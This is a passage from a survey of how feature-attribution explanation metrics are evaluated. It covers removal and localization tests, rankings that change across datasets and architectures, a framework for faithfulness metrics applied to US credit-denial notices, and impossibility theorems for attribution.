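*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) found a possible shared bias in ROAR and ROAD. Blurring an attribution map often improved its score on both tests. The paper cites the data processing inequality, a theorem which implies that blurring can't add information about the network because it uses none. The higher scores don't quite prove bias, since blurring can make a noisy map more accurate if neighbouring pixels have similar importance. But both tests use the shape of the map to alter images, so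 their agreement can't rule out a shared bias towards smooth maps.

*Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (2026) proposes that anyone who publishes a metric should report how sensitive and stable it is, how it correlates with related metrics, and which property should take priority when they diverge. Those correlations are useful only if the card also gives the settings used to compute them, such as the values that replace removed features. For example, agreement between a removal test and a planted-feature test is better evidence than agreement between two removal tests that both paint pixels black.

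## Whether rankings carry over to other data, models and fields

An attribution method that did best on ImageNet may not do best on X-rays. In most experiments that tested whether rankings carry over, the ranking changed at least partly. Hospital staff who want to use the method on X-rays can usually tell from the metric's definition whether they can compute the same metric there, but they need experiments to find out whether the method would still come first.

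### What a metric needs from the data

Gevaert and colleagues compared thirteen metric variants, nine of which work on any list of features: deletion and insertion (each in two orders), sensitivity-n, infidelity, max-sensitivity and two minimal-subset metrics. Max-sensitivity is the largest change in an explanation when the input changes slightly. The minimal-subset metrics count how many features the evaluator must remove to change the predicted class, or restore to bring it back.

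The other four metrics work only on images. Three divide the image into segments and remove whole segments instead of individual pixels. The fourth, impact coverage, adds an adversarial patch, a small pattern designed to make the network predict a different class, and measures how well the highest-scoring pixels overlap with it. Gevaert and colleagues could compute impact coverage on only three of their eight datasets, because the images in the other five were too small for a working patch. Impact coverage and max-sensitivity also require running the attribution method again on an altered image, so an auditor who has only the finished maps can't use either.

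Localization metrics need boxes or outlines marking the relevant part of an image. In *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026) left out these metrics because the columns of a table have no spatial arrangement. They also left out weight randomization, which suits deep networks better. Two of their three models were collections of decision trees, which have no layers of weights to randomize.

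Sometimes the software, rather than the formula, restricts a metric to one type of data. Quantus, a widely used evaluation library, accepts only images for one removal test, so Pereira and colleagues reshaped each table row to let Quantus treat its columns as pixels. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024) similarly adapted several image metrics and attribution methods to three-dimensional scans and point clouds, which represent objects as sets of points in space.

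### What it means to remove a feature

Even when a removal test runs on several kinds of data, removal means something different for each.

| Data | Feature | Common ways to remove it | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | pixel or segment | paint it over with an average colour, noise or a blur | new edges and shapes |
| Sentence | word, or part of a word | delete it or put a neutral symbol in its place | broken grammar or a new meaning |
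| Table row | column | insert the column's mean or most common value | combinations of values that never occur |
| Graph | node or edge | delete it | a deleted node takes its edges with it |

Deleting "not" from "the film is not good" leaves a fluent sentence with the opposite meaning, so a deletion test measures the model's response to a different claim. In a table, replacing a pensioner's age with the average might produce a 40-year-old with 45 years of work experience. Sarpong and Commey give such correlations between columns as a main caution for tables. They list comprehensiveness, sufficiency and overlap with annotated words as the standard evaluation for text, and removal of edges or groups of nodes as the standard for graphs.

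They also warn that scores for pixels, segments, tokens and words are not directly comparable unless the evaluator states how the smaller units were grouped. Suppose a model splits "unbelievable" into three tokens that score 0.2 each, while "plot" is one token that scores 0.4. "Unbelievable" ranks first if the evaluator adds its scores and second if the evaluator averages them.

Relational databases, which spread records over several linked tables, combine the problems of tables and graphs. In *A Comparative Study of Importance Attribution to Columns in Deep Learning*, Levi-Yosefi, Agmon and colleagues (2026) removed a column by replacing its values throughout the database with the mean for numbers, the median for dates and the most common value for categories. For text, they used the average of the numerical codes that represent it, which may not match any actual text. They never removed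 keys, the identifiers that link tables, because that would change the structure of the database and not just a value in it. But their models treat the database as a graph with those links as edges, and evaluators of graph explanations often remove edges.

### Eight image datasets

Gevaert and colleagues tested 14 attribution methods in 2022 and added three more in the version published in 2024. They used 256 correctly classified images from each of eight datasets.

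| Datasets | Image size | Network | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, FashionMNIST | 28 × 28 | small convolutional network | On MNIST, most methods beat random scores on nearly every metric. On FashionMNIST, the Grad-CAM family, guided backpropagation, SmoothGrad and some others fell behind. |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN (house numbers) | 32 × 32 | ResNet-20 | On the CIFAR sets, coarse and fine-grained methods led on different metrics. On SVHN, several methods beat random scores on every metric. |
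| ImageNet, Caltech-256, Places-365 | 224 × 224 | ResNet-18 | Coarse and fine-grained methods again led on different metrics, with fewer differences between datasets. |

Coarse methods such as Grad-CAM and LIME highlight whole regions, while fine-grained ones such as DeepLIFT score individual pixels. The coarse methods tended to do better on impact coverage, which treats every pixel of the patch as equally important. If only a few pixels of the patch changed the prediction, a precise map of those pixels would get a low score.

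The clearest reversal is between DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP. DeepSHAP averages DeepLIFT's scores over several baselines and takes much more computation. On ImageNet, DeepSHAP was better for 60 to 80 per cent of images on most metrics. On CIFAR-10 the difference was much smaller, and on MNIST DeepLIFT was better for most images on almost every metric. These differences were statistically significant, so the choice of images is unlikely to explain them. The cause could be either the data or the network, because the architecture changed along with the image size. The contrast between SVHN and the CIFAR sets is more informative because all three used the same architecture, though with different trained weights.

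Some results carried over to other datasets. In the weight randomization test, Gevaert and colleagues counted a method as failing if the absolute rank correlation between its maps before and after randomization was above 0.2. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed on all eight datasets, while the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients passed on all of them. However, XRAI passed on MNIST, the only dataset its developers had used for this test, and failed on others.

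Correlations between different metrics were mostly low, but versions of the same metric with different replacement values often agreed well. On ImageNet, deletion scores (most important first) using the average colour correlated at 0.87 with those using blurring and 0.85 with those using random colours. For insertion, the correlation between average and random colours was only 0.54. Gevaert and colleagues conclude that evaluators should choose one sensible replacement rather than spend time on many.

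This seems to conflict with Picard and colleagues, who found that the replacement value changed the ranking of methods considerably, but both findings can be right. Gevaert and colleagues calculated each correlation across images for one method at a time, then averaged over methods. The correlations therefore don't show which method is best, and images on which the network's output falls easily can raise them, as probably happened in Tomsett and colleagues' study. Gevaert and colleagues' suggestion to run only one of the two removal orders has the same problem, because it relies on strong negative correlations between them.

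Their main advice is to run a new benchmark for each use. The evaluator chooses a baseline, such as random scores or an edge detector, and tries many metrics on a small pilot sample. The evaluator keeps the metrics that rank methods consistently across images and don't duplicate each other, then discards methods that fail a weight randomization test, tests the rest against the baseline and compares the best ones in pairs.

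In a worked example on ImageNet, which omitted the randomization step, the pilot used 64 images to rule out every metric with a Krippendorff's alpha below 0.3. The final comparison was between Grad-CAM and DeepSHAP. Grad-CAM scored better on most of the remaining metrics, but DeepSHAP scored clearly better on segment deletion and minimal-subset deletion, so the evaluator still had to choose between them.

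### Eight image architectures

In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) applied 13 methods to eight trained networks, using the same 1,000 ImageNet photographs with object outlines for every network. One network was the convolutional ResNet-50, and the other seven were vision transformers. In ViT-B/16, attention connects every patch of the image with every other patch. Swin-B restricts attention to small windows, and two EfficientViT networks use linear attention, which needs less computation.

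The table gives two localization scores for some of the methods and networks. The first is the pointing game, scored against a box around the object. The second is the share of total attribution that falls inside the object's exact outline. VarGrad is a version of SmoothGrad based on variance.

| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | Swin-B | EfficientViT-B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.98 / 0.58 | 0.93 / 0.56 | 1.00 / 0.51 | 0.55 / 0.27 |
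| Grad-CAM++ | 0.97 / 0.51 | 0.49 / 0.44 | 1.00 / 0.50 | 0.56 / 0.30 |
| VarGrad | 0.98 / 0.58 | 0.76 / 0.40 | 0.71 / 0.39 | 0.92 / 0.57 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.97 / 0.46 | 0.85 / 0.40 | 0.79 / 0.37 | 0.92 / 0.45 |
| Gradient | 0.82 / 0.44 | 0.65 / 0.30 | 0.62 / 0.29 | 0.66 / 0.38 |

The boxes cover about 60 per cent of the average photograph, so a randomly chosen pixel would fall inside the box about that often. The outlines cover only 18 per cent. On Swin-B, Grad-CAM's highest-scoring pixel always fell inside the box, but only about half of the method's attribution was on the object. Nishankar and colleagues conclude that boxes greatly exaggerate Grad-CAM's success. The effect on Grad-CAM's rank is smaller. VarGrad equals or beats it on five of the eight networks when scored with outlines, and on four when scored with boxes.

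The average correlation between two networks' rankings of the methods was 0.35, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.21 to 0.48. It was only 0.17 between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2. The box metric may understate these correlations. On ResNet-50, eight of the eleven methods that could run scored at least 0.92, so tiny differences in score decided much of the ranking. The networks also ranged from about 9 million to 88 million parameters, so size may have contributed to the differences between their rankings.

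Faithfulness correlation hardly distinguished the methods. Its averages ranged from −0.072 to 0.085, and a statistical test found no evidence that the methods differed (p = 0.57). However, that test looks for an order that is similar across networks, so a metric that ranked the methods correctly on every network would also fail it if the correct order kept changing from one network to the next.

The spread of scores is better evidence of noise. Each image's score was a correlation over only 20 random sets of pixels. If attributions and output changes were unrelated, chance would give such correlations a standard deviation of about 1/√19, or 0.23. The observed standard deviations were 0.22 to 0.25, so scores for single images were probably almost all noise. Each set also contained 224 of the image's 50,176 pixels, and removing so few may barely affect the output.

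Nishankar and colleagues also converted all attributions to absolute values before scoring them. For f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ − x₂ at (1, 1), with zero as the replacement value, removing x₁ lowers the output by 1 and removing x₂ raises it by 1. Attributions of (1, −1) match these effects exactly, but their absolute values, (1, 1), don't show that the effects have opposite signs. The poor result therefore applies to this setup and may not hold for the metric in general. Nishankar and colleagues also limit their conclusion to the settings they tested.

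### Tables, databases and language models

Pereira and colleagues tested three methods on 32 tabular datasets. Feature ablation is occlusion applied to one column at a time, and Kernel SHAP estimates Shapley values by fitting a linear model to the outputs for many altered rows. The third was LIME. These are average scores for one group of models of middling accuracy, on rows that all the models for a dataset classified correctly:

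| Metric | LIME | Kernel SHAP | Feature ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness estimate (high is good) | 0.196 | 0.450 | 0.905 |
| Selectivity, a removal test (low is good) | 0.495 | 0.500 | 0.488 |
| Average sensitivity to small changes (low is good) | 0.170 | 1.110 | 0.134 |

Feature ablation scores best by a wide margin on the faithfulness estimate, but Pereira and colleagues suspect that this is because the metric, like the method itself, perturbs features and measures the change in output. On selectivity, the three methods score almost equally.

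Kernel SHAP's instability may come from how it was run in the benchmark, which used only 200 samples (altered rows) per explanation, although the datasets had 93 columns on average and as many as 1,776. Levi-Yosefi and colleagues follow a common rule of 2N + 2,048 samples for N columns, which would be 2,234 for 93 columns. With too few samples, Kernel SHAP can give the same row different scores on different runs. The benchmark also took only five rows per class where possible, so its averages for individual datasets are imprecise.

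For relational databases, Levi-Yosefi and colleagues compared four methods that score a column's importance to a model's predictions overall, not to a single output. They used four regression tasks, such as predicting a Formula 1 driver's average finishing position, and four classification tasks, such as predicting whether a driver would fail to finish a race. They ran every task on two architectures. The methods agreed much more on regression than on classification, and the choice of architecture affected agreement less. With only four tasks of each type, the difference could be specific to these tasks.

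The fidelity metric, which removes or keeps the top columns, sometimes gave nearly the same score to different rankings. In a task about adverse events in clinical trials, Kernel SHAP and a method that learns which columns suffice for the prediction had nearly the same fidelity scores, although their ranking similarity was 0.68 for the top 20 per cent of columns, where 1 is full agreement. Different columns can contain the same information, and in that case a larger test set would not help the metric distinguish the rankings.

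Researchers in some fields also use agreement between attribution methods as an evaluation criterion. *EEG-Xplain* (2026), which explains models of brain recordings, treats a high average rank correlation between methods as a sign that the conclusions are robust. When methods disagree, it uses faithfulness metrics to choose between them.

*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) gives reason to doubt this use of agreement. Xie and Al-Moubayed took features from GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model, using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features. They trained small classifiers to recognize positive film reviews from these features and computed attributions for the classifiers. They then changed each feature inside GPT-2 and measured how much the model's preference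 for "wonderful" over "awful" shifted.

SHAP, Integrated Gradients and a variant of gradient times input had rank correlations of 0.42 to 0.80 with each other on the more complex classifier, but only 0.20 to 0.28 with the size of the measured effects and close to zero with their direction. However, the attributions explained the small classifier, while the effects were measured in GPT-2. Even an exact explanation of the classifier would correlate poorly with the effects if GPT-2 used the features differently. Measuring how the same changes affect the classifier's output would help to show whether the low correlations came from inaccurate attributions or from this difference between the models.

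Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so that they knew where the sentiment had changed. When they added a clause expressing sentiment, SHAP distinguished changed features from randomly chosen ones fairly well, scoring 0.79 where chance is 0.5. When they deleted a sentiment word, the score was only 0.52. They suggest that a deletion changes many features slightly, making each change hard to detect. A method that can identify content present in an input may therefore not help detect missing content.

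### Separating the causes of failed transfer

A ranking can change because the attribution methods work differently on the new model or data, because the metric does, or because the sample is too small to rank the methods reliably.

A change in a sensitivity-n ranking between MNIST and ImageNet could be partly noise. When Gevaert and colleagues ran sensitivity-n 100 times on the same 256 images per dataset, noise accounted for a much larger share of the variation than it did for a version that removes image segments, especially on large images. Rankings are also less certain when few networks are tested. With eight networks and eleven methods, Nishankar and colleagues could confirm that a method differed from the best one only if their average ranks were more than 5.34 places apart, nearly half the scale.

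In general, noise is probably not the main reason rankings differ. *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024) found that rankings differed greatly between datasets, models and evaluation procedures but stayed highly consistent between checkpoints, which are copies of one network saved at different stages of training. If the rankings were mostly noise, they should have varied between checkpoints too. The same study found that ROAD, which had produced more consistent rankings on CIFAR-10, did no better than simple baselines on a wider range of models and datasets.

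An evaluator can use a second metric with different assumptions to tell a change in the method from a change in the metric. Grad-CAM did badly on EfficientViT-B2 with both boxes and outlines. Both metrics are valid only if the network relies on the object, so Grad-CAM would also score badly if the network relied on the background. That is less likely because VarGrad put 57 per cent of its attribution on the object in the same network. Nishankar and colleagues also found that EfficientViT's final features vary less across the image than Swin-B's, which leaves Grad-CAM with less information about where the object is. Together, these findings are fairly good evidence that Grad-CAM itself works worse on EfficientViT-B2.

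The evidence about Grad-CAM++ on ViT-B/16 is more mixed. Its highest-scoring pixel fell inside the box less often than a random pixel would, yet it had the second-best score of six methods when the evaluation used outlines. The pointing game depends on a single pixel, so it can give a low score to a map that is mostly in the right place. Grad-CAM++ does have a fault on this network, because it divides by a quantity that can come close to zero when attention connects every patch. Its max-sensitivity rose from 0.19 on ResNet-50 to 17.18 on ViT-B/16. In a rerun on 100 images, the median was about 2 and the worst image scored 523, so a few extreme failures dominate the average.

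Some metrics give scores that change with the data for purely mathematical reasons. Pereira and colleagues measured the complexity of an explanation by its entropy, which is low when a few columns get most of the attribution. The highest possible entropy is the natural logarithm of the number of columns, which is 1.39 for a table with four columns and 7.48 for one with 1,776, so scores from the two tables are not comparable even if the method works equally well on both.

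The effect of an attribution method's settings can also be mistaken for an effect of the data. In *Decomposition of Evidence, Contradiction, and Fragility in Perturbation Responses* (2026), one of two baselines for Integrated Gradients did better on FunnyBirds and the other did better on ImageNet. A researcher who used only one baseline might conclude that Integrated Gradients suits one dataset better than the other, when a different baseline would have narrowed the gap. Similarly, Grad-CAM's max-sensitivity on ViT-B/16 was 1.94 in Nishankar and colleagues' main experiment but 0.27 in their rerun, a difference they attribute to the software and the choice of layer.

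Planted features allow the most direct test of whether a method works differently on two networks. An evaluator could train a convolutional network and a transformer on the same watermarked images with random labels, as in Zhou and colleagues' tests. If a method found the watermark in only one network, the evaluator would know that the method had failed on the other, at least for watermarks.

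## Choosing a metric by what the explanation claims and what it is for

When two metrics disagree because they measure different properties, someone has to decide which property matters. Shanklin and colleagues propose writing faithfulness metrics in a common form to see exactly where they differ, then finding reasons to prefer one in the explanation's intended use.

### Three parts of a faithfulness metric

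In their description, a faithfulness metric consists of:

- a set of comparisons, which are the altered inputs on which the evaluator runs the model
- a rule for assessing the model's output on each altered input
- a rule for combining the assessments into one score.

For infidelity, the comparisons are randomly perturbed copies of the input, the assessment is the squared error in the output change that the attribution predicts, and the combining rule is an average. Comprehensiveness for a single set of named features needs only one comparison, the input without those features, and the assessment is the drop in output. Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight metrics in this form without changing how any of them ranks explanations, and sort the metrics into three groups.

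| Group | What should happen if the explanation is good | Metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Correspondence | The scores predict or track changes in the output | infidelity, faithfulness correlation |
| Dependence | Disturbing the highlighted features moves the output | comprehensiveness, AOPC, prediction gap on important features |
| Retained support and invariance | The highlighted features alone keep the output high, or disturbing the others leaves it unchanged | sufficiency, insertion, prediction gap on unimportant features |

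The prediction-gap metrics add noise to features and measure how far the predicted probability moves in either direction. A rise in the output lowers an explanation's comprehensiveness score, so even metrics in the same group can give conflicting results.

ROAR doesn't fit this form because it retrains the model. The pointing game doesn't fit either, because it uses only the attribution map and a bounding box, and every assessment of this form has to depend on the model's output.

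Two of these metrics can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders, even for a function of only three features. Let s = 0.6 max(x₁, x₂) + 0.4x₃, with the input (1, 1, 1) and a replacement value of 0, so the output is 1. One explanation names only x₁ and the other names only x₃.

| Named feature | Output without it | Comprehensiveness (high is good) | Output with it alone | Sufficiency (low is good) |
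|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1.0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| x₃ | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Comprehensiveness favours x₃ because x₂ makes up for the loss of x₁, while sufficiency favours x₁ because it supports more of the output on its own. Both results are exact calculations on a known function, so noise can't be the cause of the disagreement.

Changing only how many features the evaluator removes at a time can also reverse how a single metric ranks two explanations. The Shapley values for this function are (0.3, 0.3, 0.4), and the effects of removing one feature at a time are (0, 0, 0.4). If the evaluator computes infidelity by removing single features, the Shapley values have an error of 0.06 and the removal effects have an error of 0. If the evaluator removes pairs of features, the error of the Shapley values is still 0.06, but the error of the removal effects rises to 0.12.

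Rankings by necessity and by sufficiency also differ in practice. *Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026) measured the influence of the factors that language models cited as reasons for their own decisions. The correlation between the two rankings of these factors ranged across models from 0.18 to 0.35 when the models recommended an adviser, and from 0.38 to 0.87 when they monitored prompts. *Interpreting Interpretations* (2020) had already proposed grading attributions on the two properties separately. It also proposed checking whether equal shares of the attribution correspond to equal degrees of necessity or sufficiency, which a metric based only on the order of the features can't detect.

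### Why faithfulness leaves the choice open

Shanklin and colleagues consider three possible reasons for such disagreements. Researchers might have rival ideas of what faithfulness is, share one idea but make it precise in different ways, or measure the same precise quantity with different errors. They argue that the second fits best, because all eight metrics check a claim about the model against its outputs, but the claims differ.

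They also argue, independently of the eight metrics, that the word "faithful" doesn't specify which claim to test. An explanation is faithful only if its claim is true, but people can read the same list of features as several different claims.

This second argument is stronger. All eight metrics share a standard of accuracy partly because of how Shanklin and colleagues chose them, since the form they use covers only metrics that judge a fixed model by its outputs. Someone who wants explanations to match the network's internal reasoning would object to all eight. Measurement error also still causes disagreement, as the single-pixel and faithfulness correlation results showed. Shanklin and colleagues accept that a replacement value may sometimes be part of an explanation's claim and sometimes only an imperfect way of testing it.

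If they are right, an evaluator should ask which claim people will take from the explanation, instead of looking for the one correct faithfulness metric. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Chen, Subhash and colleagues, 2022) had argued more generally that the properties an explanation needs depend on its context. A refused loan applicant needs a short list of features, each of which would change the model's output if it were changed. Someone vetting a medical risk model may prefer a complete account and have time to read it.

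### Credit-denial notices

Shanklin and colleagues test their approach on the notices that US lenders send to applicants they refuse. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require lenders to give the principal reasons for a refusal. According to the official commentary, the reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", and a lender may not leave out a principal reason. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. In 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau withdrew its guidance on applying these rules to complex algorithms, but the requirements still stand.

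The commentary gives two examples of how a lender can choose the reasons, but doesn't prescribe a method. In both examples, the lender finds the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average, which is taken over either people who just passed or all applicants.

*Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair, Feng and colleagues, 2022) describes the Wells Fargo procedure. The lender chooses a reference profile that the model would approve and compares the profile's predicted log-odds of default, ln(p/(1 − p)), with the applicant's. It then uses Shapley values to divide the difference among the factors, taking replacement values from the reference profile. The factors with the largest shares become the stated reasons.

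Nair and colleagues recommend treating strongly correlated features as one factor, which can change the reasons in a lender's notice. In their simulated example, one applicant had a predicted default probability of 86 per cent. With ten separate features, the two largest shares went to measures of overdue debt (31 and 29 per cent), ahead of the age of the applicant's credit history (27 per cent). After grouping, overdue debt had 76 per cent as a single factor and credit age came second with 30 per cent. (Other factors had negative shares.) A notice with two reasons would therefore mention credit age only if the lender had grouped the features.

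Shanklin and colleagues show that selecting the largest shares is equivalent to choosing the list that scores best on a version of faithfulness correlation. This version gives most weight to comparisons that replace very few or nearly all of the factors. A lender who used it to check the procedure would always get the best possible result, so what matters is whether the metric suits a credit notice. Shanklin and colleagues examine only the metric's comparisons and leave its other two parts for later work.

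A notice explains why the lender refused an applicant instead of approving them, and it should help the applicant see where they fell short. Both purposes favour a reference profile close to the passing score. Nair and colleagues' procedure allows this, but their example uses the 75th percentile of every feature. That profile has a predicted default probability of 1.6 per cent, far below the 25 per cent cutoff for refusal. Regulation B supports a reference near the passing score but doesn't require one, since the commentary also accepts a comparison with all applicants.

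Even a reference near the passing score leaves room for choice. In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) simulated an applicant who had a recent serious delinquency and was using 53 per cent of their available revolving credit. When they compared the applicant with a broad sample of applicants who had narrowly passed, delinquency was the main reason for the refusal. The main reason became revolving credit use when they limited the sample to people with delinquency histories more like the applicant's, who used only 27 per cent of their revolving credit on average. The applicant and the model were the same in both comparisons, and Sudjianto and Burakov point out that the Shapley rule doesn't determine which comparison to use.

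The setting gives even less guidance on how to treat factors that act together. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high credit use add 4 to the log-odds of default only when both are present. Two other factors act independently.

| Factor | Share under the Shapley procedure | Fall in log-odds if only this factor improves |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
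| High credit use | 2 | 4 |
| Delinquency | 3 | 3 |
| Recent credit inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons would list delinquency and inquiries, although correcting either of the other factors would help the applicant more. The applicant would also have no reason to check the lender's record of credit use, even if it were wrong. This supports ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone, as does Chen and colleagues' requirement for loan applicants. But that method gives no credit to either of two factors when each is enough on its own to trigger a penalty, as with max. Shanklin and colleagues leave the question open, which seems right because the law requires the principal reasons but doesn't define how to divide a joint effect.

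### Stating the question and the settings

The description by Shanklin and colleagues takes the output being explained as given, usually the score of the predicted class. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) argues that, for images, this choice also needs to be stated. People may want to know why a network predicted "husky", why it predicted "husky" and not "shih-tzu", or why it predicted a dog at all, which concerns a group of classes.

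An invented example shows why these questions need different maps. Suppose that huskies and shih-tzus are the only dogs among a network's classes.

| Image | Husky | Shih-tzu | All dogs | Husky minus shih-tzu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Fur covered | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Eyes covered | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0 |

The fur matters more than the eyes to the scores for "husky" and "dog", but the eyes matter more to the choice between husky and shih-tzu. An ordinary deletion test measures only the change in the husky score, so it would penalize a map that correctly highlighted the eyes to explain "husky and not shih-tzu".

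Elisha and colleagues propose four metrics for such questions. One starts from a map of the evidence for an alternative class B over the predicted class A. The evaluator blacks out the top 10 per cent of pixels, then the top 20 per cent, and so on up to 90, and averages the probability of A minus the probability of B. A high score is good, because removing the evidence for B should increase A's lead. The metric fits the question better than deletion does, but it still relies on the network's response to blacked-out images. Elisha and colleagues report the same overall pattern of results with blurring and noise.

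Sarpong and Commey propose a checklist of ten things to report with any attribution:

1. the model and the exact output under explanation
2. what counts as a feature, and any processing of the scores before display
3. the baseline
4. what it means for a feature to be absent
5. the path or sampling strategy
6. which mathematical properties the method has
7. the number of samples, the random seeds and the uncertainty
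8. the result of a sanity check, such as randomizing the model's weights
9. at least one faithfulness metric and one stability metric
10. known weaknesses that apply to the case.

The first five items would expose most of the hidden choices in the credit and dog examples. The ninth item is weaker because Sarpong and Commey accept infidelity, comprehensiveness with sufficiency, ROAR, or insertion and deletion as the faithfulness metric, but Shanklin and colleagues prove that infidelity, comprehensiveness and sufficiency can each reverse another's ranking. A researcher could therefore complete the checklist with whichever metric gave the best result. If researchers also had to state why they chose the metric, as Shanklin and colleagues recommend, such a choice would be easier to challenge.

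### What the impossibility theorems imply for metrics

Some attribution methods can't reliably answer certain questions, however well an evaluator chooses the metric. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues prove this for complete and linear methods in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022). A method is complete if its scores add up to the change in the model's output from the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of functions of individual features, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function. Integrated Gradients and SHAP have both properties.

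Suppose a loan applicant with an income of x = 1 wants to know whether a slightly higher income would raise their approval score. Two possible models are

f(x) = x

g(x) = 3x up to x = 0.5, and 2 − x above that

Both models output 0 at the baseline x = 0 and 1 at x = 1. With only one feature, completeness forces an attribution of 1 in both cases. But a little more income raises the score under f and lowers it under g, so the applicant can't use the attribution to decide what to do.

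The theorem extends this to models with many features, under two assumptions. The baseline must include values outside the range of changes that the user cares about. The possible models must also be varied enough to combine any relevant behaviour near the input with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere, which neural networks of reasonable size are. Then, for any rule that uses only the attribution to decide which of two behaviours a model has near the input,

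lowest success rate for the first behaviour + lowest success rate for the second ≤ 1

Tossing a coin achieves 1/2 + 1/2 = 1, so no such rule can guarantee a better result.

This is a worst-case guarantee, and networks trained on real data might be easier to explain, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing at predicting whether raising a feature would raise the output, and at finding features the output was sensitive to. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME could do better on simple tabular data, but every method was about as good as guessing for single pixels in images. The theorem doesn't cover the gradient, because the gradient isn't complete. For small enough changes, the gradient reliably shows whether the output is sensitive to a feature, and in the income example it is 1 for f and −1 for g.

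Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove a different result about ranking correlated features by their overall importance to a model. They define three requirements:

- A faithful ranking agrees with the attribution scores for the model.
- A stable ranking is the same for every retrained version of the model.
- A complete ranking orders every pair of features, with no ties. (This has nothing to do with scores adding up.)

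Suppose that income and debt-to-income ratio are so closely correlated that one trained model scores income higher and another scores the debt ratio higher. A complete ranking must put one of them first, and a stable ranking must keep that order for both models, so a ranking that is both complete and stable contradicts one model's scores. The proof assumes only that two such models exist, which is plausible for strongly correlated features. Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68 per cent of 77 public datasets.

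Their remedy is to average the scores over many retrained models and accept ties. This is reasonable for someone studying which features matter in general, but less suitable for credit notices, which have to describe the factors scored by the model that refused the applicant, not by 25 others the lender never used. If the stated reasons change when the lender retrains the model, the explanations may reflect a real change in the model.

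Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem concerns what people can infer from the scores of methods that satisfy both completeness and linearity. Caraker and colleagues mistakenly describe it as a proof that no method can have both properties, but SHAP does.

Neither theorem rules out a valid metric, and Bilodeau and colleagues used a clear one in their experiments. They changed one feature in small steps, by up to 10 per cent of its range in each direction, and checked whether the attribution predicted how the output changed. They could determine the right answer because they had specified exactly what they wanted to know.

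The theorems affect the choice of metric. In the income example, a deletion test with a replacement value of 0 gives the same perfect result for f and g, so it can't show that the attribution would mislead an applicant under g. Testing a claim about small changes requires comparisons close to the input. Caraker and colleagues' result also means that, when features are strongly correlated, a ranking without ties can't score perfectly on both agreement with each model's scores and stability after retraining. A low stability score in that case is not evidence of unfaithfulness.

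Bilodeau and colleagues also conclude that once someone has defined the question precisely enough to test an explanation, they can often answer it by running the model directly. A lender whose model uses ten factors can recalculate the applicant's score with each one changed and may not need an attribution. Attributions are more useful when there are thousands of features to search, or when a developer doesn't yet know what to look for.

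### Whether evaluators can choose a convenient purpose

If the right metric depends on the purpose, and people choose the purpose, the choice of metric still seems subjective. Shanklin and colleagues could reply that people can argue about this choice in public. A lender can cite the regulation to defend a reference near the passing score, and a critic can cite the same text in response. People can't argue in the same way with someone who simply finds one heatmap more convincing. Once the evaluator has fixed the comparisons, the assessment and the combining rule, the metric also gives a definite result that others can reproduce.

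This answers only the part of the objection about subjective impressions. The choice of settings is still subjective wherever the explanation's purpose doesn't determine it, as with joint effects in credit notices. Two careful evaluators could then defend different metrics and reach opposite conclusions, even though both results are reproducible.

Evaluators could also choose a purpose after seeing which metric favours their method. In the three-feature example, a developer whose method names x₁ could claim that the purpose calls for sufficient features, while a rival whose method names x₃ could claim that it calls for necessary ones. This is easy when there are many metrics to choose from. If two methods are equally good and each of eight independent metrics is equally likely to favour either one, the chance that a developer's method wins on at least one metric is 1 − (1/2)⁸, or 99.6 per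 cent. Real metrics are correlated, so the true chance is lower, but it could still be high.

Medical researchers register a trial's main outcome before collecting data, to avoid choosing it after seeing the results. Evaluators of attributions could likewise publish the purpose, the metric and its settings before computing any scores. This safeguard would be weaker for attributions because a trial takes years, whereas a developer can run eight metrics in an afternoon and register the one with the most favorable result the next day.

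Registration also wouldn't stop a developer from choosing a metric that is known to suit the method. Picard and colleagues proved that gradient times input gets the best possible deletion score on a linear model when the replacement value is zero, so a developer could choose that test knowing the result in advance. A stronger safeguard is to let someone with no stake in the method, such as the hospital that will use the explanations, choose the metric, and to test the methods on data that their developers haven't seen. For credit notices, a regulator could require each lender to use the same reference rule for every applicant, so that the lender couldn't pick the comparison that produced the most convenient reason in each case.
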